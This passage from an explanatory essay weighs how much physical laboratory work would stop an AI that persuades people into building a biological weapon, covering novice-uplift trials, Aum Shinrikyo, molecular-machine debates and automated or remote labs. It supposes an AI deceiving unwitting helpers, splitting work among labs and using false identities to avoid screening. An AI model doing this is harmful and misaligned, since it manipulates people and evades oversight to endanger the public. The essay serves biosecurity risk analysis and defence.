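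Suppliers ship across borders, so one country's rules only partly protect others. Hopkins, who compares American policy with initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, thinks the size of the American market could spread screening faster than diplomacy. A foreign company that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories must meet the American standard, and may find it simplest to screen all its orders that way. A company with no American customers lacks this incentive, which is why Hopkins also recommends aligning the American rules with international technical standards.

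## What physical work stands between a plan and a weapon

After a tube of DNA gets past a supplier's checks, somebody still has to turn it into a working weapon, make enough of it and release it. Physical friction is the time, skill, equipment, materials and failed attempts this work takes. It bears on the fourth premise of the persuasion argument, that what the AI gets people to do is enough to cause a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons already exist, so most of the friction that could still stop an AI is in biology.

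### What a helper brings

Much of the difficulty comes from the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera includes the muscle memory and sense memory needed for delicate laboratory procedures, which people usually learn from a hands-on mentor. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, textbooks alone can't teach the related skill of working out why one experiment failed and how to fix the next.

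How much friction a persuaded helper removes depends on who the helper is:

| Part of the friction | What an untrained helper adds | What an expert with a laboratory adds | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Almost nothing | A lot, within their specialty | Skills from other specialties |
| Equipment | A room, and whatever the AI can pay for | A working laboratory | Colleagues who may notice unusual work |
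| Materials | A delivery address | A record as a genuine customer | Supplier screening |
| Quantity | Very little | Laboratory amounts | Production on a larger scale |
| Time | Spare hours | Working hours | Waiting for living things to grow |
| Failed attempts | Failures they can't explain | Failures they can often diagnose | The need to try again |

Building a weapon usually requires several difficult steps to succeed in sequence. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that if each of seven steps has an even chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1 percent. If AI help raised the chance of success to 90 percent for three of the steps, the overall chance would be about 4.6 percent, which is still low but almost six times as high.

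These figures assume only one try at each step. With five independent tries at each, the chance of completing all seven rises to about 80 percent. But someone who can't tell why an attempt failed will probably fail in the same way again, so their tries aren't independent, and extra ones raise their chance of success by much less.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how much AI advice helps novices do laboratory work is a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit research organisation, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants could work in a laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The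 researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the way scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a stand-in virus that causes no known disease. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so.

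So few people finished that this comparison is very imprecise, compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. To use more of the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no gain, and even a loss, but it makes a very large gain unlikely.

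AI did seem to help people get started. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner.

More than half of the group without AI completed that task using only the internet, although the researchers had expected it to be hard for novices because it relies on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. This fits an argument by Revill and Jefferson, who study biological weapons policy, that information technology has partly eroded the barrier of tacit knowledge. A video can show what healthy cells look like, which is hard to put into words.

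The conditions were easier than those of a real attempt in most respects. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But participants had at most 156 hours and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, whereas a real helper might have a year and could pay for lessons.

### What forecasters expected

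Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The group consisted of biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecasts for completing the core tasks were:

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
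| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, though there were only 17. They may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Among those who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, their median estimate was 0.7 percent. They evidently thought that laboratory skill matters, but that a fivefold gain in it would not increase outbreaks fivefold.

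An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had looked more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task, getting bacteria to produce a harmless precursor of insulin. Three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, as did one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what people could have done without that help.

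While the Los Alamos researchers were preparing the study, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

### Bad advice and clumsy hands

People disagreed about why success rates were low in the Active Site trial. Some blamed the novices' lack of tacit knowledge, while others thought the AI models of 2025 weren't good enough. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* helped to separate the two explanations. For the paper, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, went through participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

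The reanalysis focused on a part of the DNA task that requires no manual skill, choosing the right pieces from a supplied set. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their last attempt with pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded.

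If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, wrong advice seems to explain a substantial part of the failure on this task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that they cope much better with poorly written questions than the 2025 models did.

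The trial's results therefore describe AI as it was in mid-2025. During the study, developers released four new leading models, according to an article by one of the trial's authors for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The author wants a new trial about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, but the author thinks a shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money.

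No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. The most relevant later evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that models outperform experts with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's conclusion that novices with an AI model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", meaning work with physical samples. That conclusion conflicts with a simple reading of the Active Site trial, but it is based on internal studies that outsiders can't examine in the same detail.

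### Novices at a computer

AI makes a much larger difference when the work stays on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare the two groups.

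The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI averaged 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times. The novices got less out of the models probably because they didn't know what to ask or which answers to trust.

In the Active Site trial, the novices directed the work themselves, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine. An AI that had persuaded someone to carry out its own plan wouldn't wait for questions. It could demand a photograph after every step and tell the person exactly what to do next. The trial may therefore understate what an AI could achieve through an obedient novice. It may also overstate what an AI could achieve through someone who doesn't know the real goal, because the participants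 knew theirs and could use their own judgement, while an unwitting intermediary might not notice an obvious problem.

How well an AI would direct the work is also uncertain. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria drawn from what the laboratories had decided. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. One-sentence hints improved their answers, so they seem to have had the knowledge but failed to apply it. The test dates from September 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. A laboratory's choice isn't always the best one, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse science.

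### Why experts may be the more useful helpers

People who worry about AI and biology often object that novices are the wrong people to test. An expert who lacks one skill may need only one good answer to finish a project, while a novice needs hundreds. Experts can also tell when an AI is wrong. If so, AI would make experts dangerous well before novices, and a trial could find little benefit for novices when experts were already dangerous.

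No published trial has measured how much AI helps experts in a physical laboratory. Such a trial would be hard to run because experts differ so much that two groups of them are difficult to compare. Researchers could instead have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the results. METR notes that recruiting teams of experts is also harder than recruiting novices, and that success is harder to define when the research is new.

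An expert is more useful to an AI that must act through other people, and riskier to approach. But even an expert who knows exactly what they are making can be wrong about what it is for. Someone who believes they are helping to develop a vaccine has no reason to refuse, and colleagues who see the work have little reason to be suspicious.

An AI with money could also divide the work among several competent laboratories, each with a plausible contract. This would avoid many of the mistakes that make amateurs' plans likely to fail. RAND's biosecurity researchers, in a report summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, think limits on materials and information might stop individuals with few resources, but well-resourced groups may be able to get around them. An AI that had recruited several experts would be closer to a well-resourced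 group. The researchers propose pooling reports from AI companies, DNA suppliers and other vendors, because orders that look ambiguous individually may form a recognisable pattern together.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a good historical test of what happens when persuasion isn't the constraint. It had thousands of followers, a great deal of money and its own laboratories. People with graduate training in science led its biological programme, and some members were willing to kill on their leader's orders. In the early 1990s the cult repeatedly tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, but no deaths are known to have resulted.

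An AI that had reached the same position by persuasion would have had devoted helpers who knew the purpose and kept the secret, which would have fully satisfied the third premise of the persuasion argument. The plan would still have failed at the fourth premise, because what the helpers made didn't work.

*Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* summarises a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes. She considers a lack of specialised knowledge the greatest barrier to making biological weapons, because they depend on living organisms that are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably. Programmes have rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Programmes also need to be organised so that people share what they learn, because a group can't improve otherwise.

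Secrecy makes such sharing difficult because a group in hiding can't freely consult outside specialists or openly hire experienced staff. An AI that divided a project among unwitting helpers would make sharing even harder, because the helpers wouldn't know about each other. The AI could collect their reports and advise them as an experienced colleague would, but it would learn only what they could describe or photograph, which would leave out most tacit knowledge.

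Aum isn't conclusive evidence that the difficulty of the physical work will keep stopping attackers. It is a single group, and it had no adviser as knowledgeable as a current AI model. Good advice might have prevented some of its errors. The cult was also capable of difficult technical work. It made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people, though the attack could have killed far more.

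The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 infected 22 people and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The FBI concluded that the sender was a senior scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If that is right, one person with the skill, equipment and materials did what a rich cult could not, though five deaths are far from a global catastrophe. An AI would gain far more by persuading such a person than by recruiting a thousand devoted amateurs. But few such people exist, and they work under security rules, so the AI would still have to persuade particular gatekeepers.

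States have overcome the physical obstacles to making biological weapons. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and investigators later traced the outbreak to an accidental release. But the Soviet programme had the staff and budget of a superpower and didn't need to hide from the police.

### The dispute over molecular machines

Aum tried to use existing organisms, whereas in Yudkowsky's mail-order story the AI designs wholly new molecular machines and an unskilled person only has to mix what arrives. If such a design worked, most of the practical difficulty would disappear. Critics reply that new molecular designs almost never work the first time, and that only experiments can show what is wrong with them.

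One attempt supports the critics. In the early 2000s a group of researchers set out to build tiny factories that would assemble diamond-like materials from individual atoms. They published detailed simulations of tools that might put carbon atoms in place. When the physicist Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham tried to work with real diamond, they got only a few poor images of its surface in about ten months, so they switched to silicon, which was easier to handle. The diamond experiment stalled because the team could barely see where the atoms were, while the simulations had dealt with how a tool would place them.

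In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares start their case from living cells rather than diamond. Algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day, and every cell contains machinery that builds proteins from coded instructions. Evolution can improve such machines only through small changes that are mostly useful by themselves, so Yudkowsky and Soares think a designer who could make many changes at once would find much better machines. They accept that an AI would need some physical tests, but doubt these would slow a superintelligence much.

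Algae prove that self-copying machines can exist, but they evolved through billions of years of trial and error, so they don't show that anyone could design a new kind with few experiments.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. How much this would help depends on the experiments. Suppose that a project needs *W* years of human thought and *N* rounds of experiments, each of which takes time *t* and has to finish before the next begins. An AI that thinks *s* times faster than a person would need

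*W*/*s* + *N*·*t*.

If a project needs 30 years of thought and 200 week-long rounds of experiments, an AI that speeds up the thinking 10,000 times would finish it in about a day, but the experiments would still take nearly four years. Making the AI even faster would barely shorten the project. If it were so good at design that it needed only 10 rounds, the whole project would take about ten weeks. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about *N*, the number of rounds that better reasoning can't replace.

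The best available evidence on this question comes from protein research. AlphaFold 2 largely settled whether protein folding could be predicted, and specialised AI models can now design new proteins that attach to chosen targets. But many designs still fail, and researchers have to test them in a laboratory to find out which.

Testing can matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a machine needed ten new parts and each design independently had a 10 percent chance of working. If the AI chose one untested design for each part, the chance that all ten worked would be one in ten billion. If it could test 40 designs for each part, it would have about an 86 percent chance of finding a working design for all ten, but somebody would have to run those 400 tests.

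Even this example favors the AI, because it assumes that ten parts which work separately would also work together. However, AI has designed some larger things that work, including the complete genomes of 16 functional viruses that infect bacteria, according to a Hindustan Times report on a study published in Science in August 2026. Those viruses are more complicated than a single protein, but viruses of the same kind already existed in nature and could serve as a model.

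Critics also say that a mail-order supplier delivers far too little material to hurt many people. This is a good objection to anything that can't reproduce, but something that can would need only about 40 doublings to grow from a millionth of a gram to a tonne. At one doubling a day, that would take less than six weeks if nothing limited growth. In the story, the small delivery is therefore a serious obstacle only if the first machine doesn't work.

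### Automated and remote laboratories

An AI may not need a person to do each experiment. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds, the combined system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a standard protein, and the cost of the ingredients fell from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. According to Hindustan Times, people still had to keep the laboratory running.

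Those six rounds tested about 6,000 mixtures each. Automation can therefore replace a long series of small experiments with a few very large ones, which reduces *N* when the experiments don't depend on one another. It can't shorten the time cells take to grow.

Robots also replace some human skill. In an experiment in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle tasks that combine biology and software, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote a procedure that a laboratory robot followed to join pieces of DNA successfully. Most of the novices in the Active Site trial failed at a similar task. A robot can repeat a movement precisely without learning it from a mentor, but someone has to install and maintain it, and it can't improvise with equipment it wasn't built to use.

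Automation would reduce the number of people an AI had to persuade, but when the jobs look innocent, it may help the AI more by preventing mistakes than by leaving fewer people who might report it. In the earlier example, ten helpers each have a 1 percent chance of reporting the job and an 80 percent chance of doing it properly. If an automated laboratory let the AI use two helpers instead, the chance that nobody reported it would rise only from 90 to 98 percent, while the chance that all of them succeeded would rise from 11 to 64 percent.

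Remote laboratories run experiments that customers order over the internet, so a customer can have laboratory work done without owning any equipment. An AI could submit work under a false identity, and the technicians who load the machines might know little about its purpose. In that case, the AI would only have to deceive the staff who accept customers.

But a government or company can also guard an automated laboratory, because it has an owner, a limited number of machines and software through which every job must pass. The operator can check who the customer is, screen the requested work, keep records and require a qualified person to approve anything unusual, much as a DNA supplier does with orders. No one can do this for an unknown person working at home. A fully automated laboratory with weak checks could be more dangerous than a persuaded novice, because it would supply skill and equipment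 as well as labour. With strong checks, it might be harder for an AI to use than an ordinary laboratory where a trusted employee can work unobserved.
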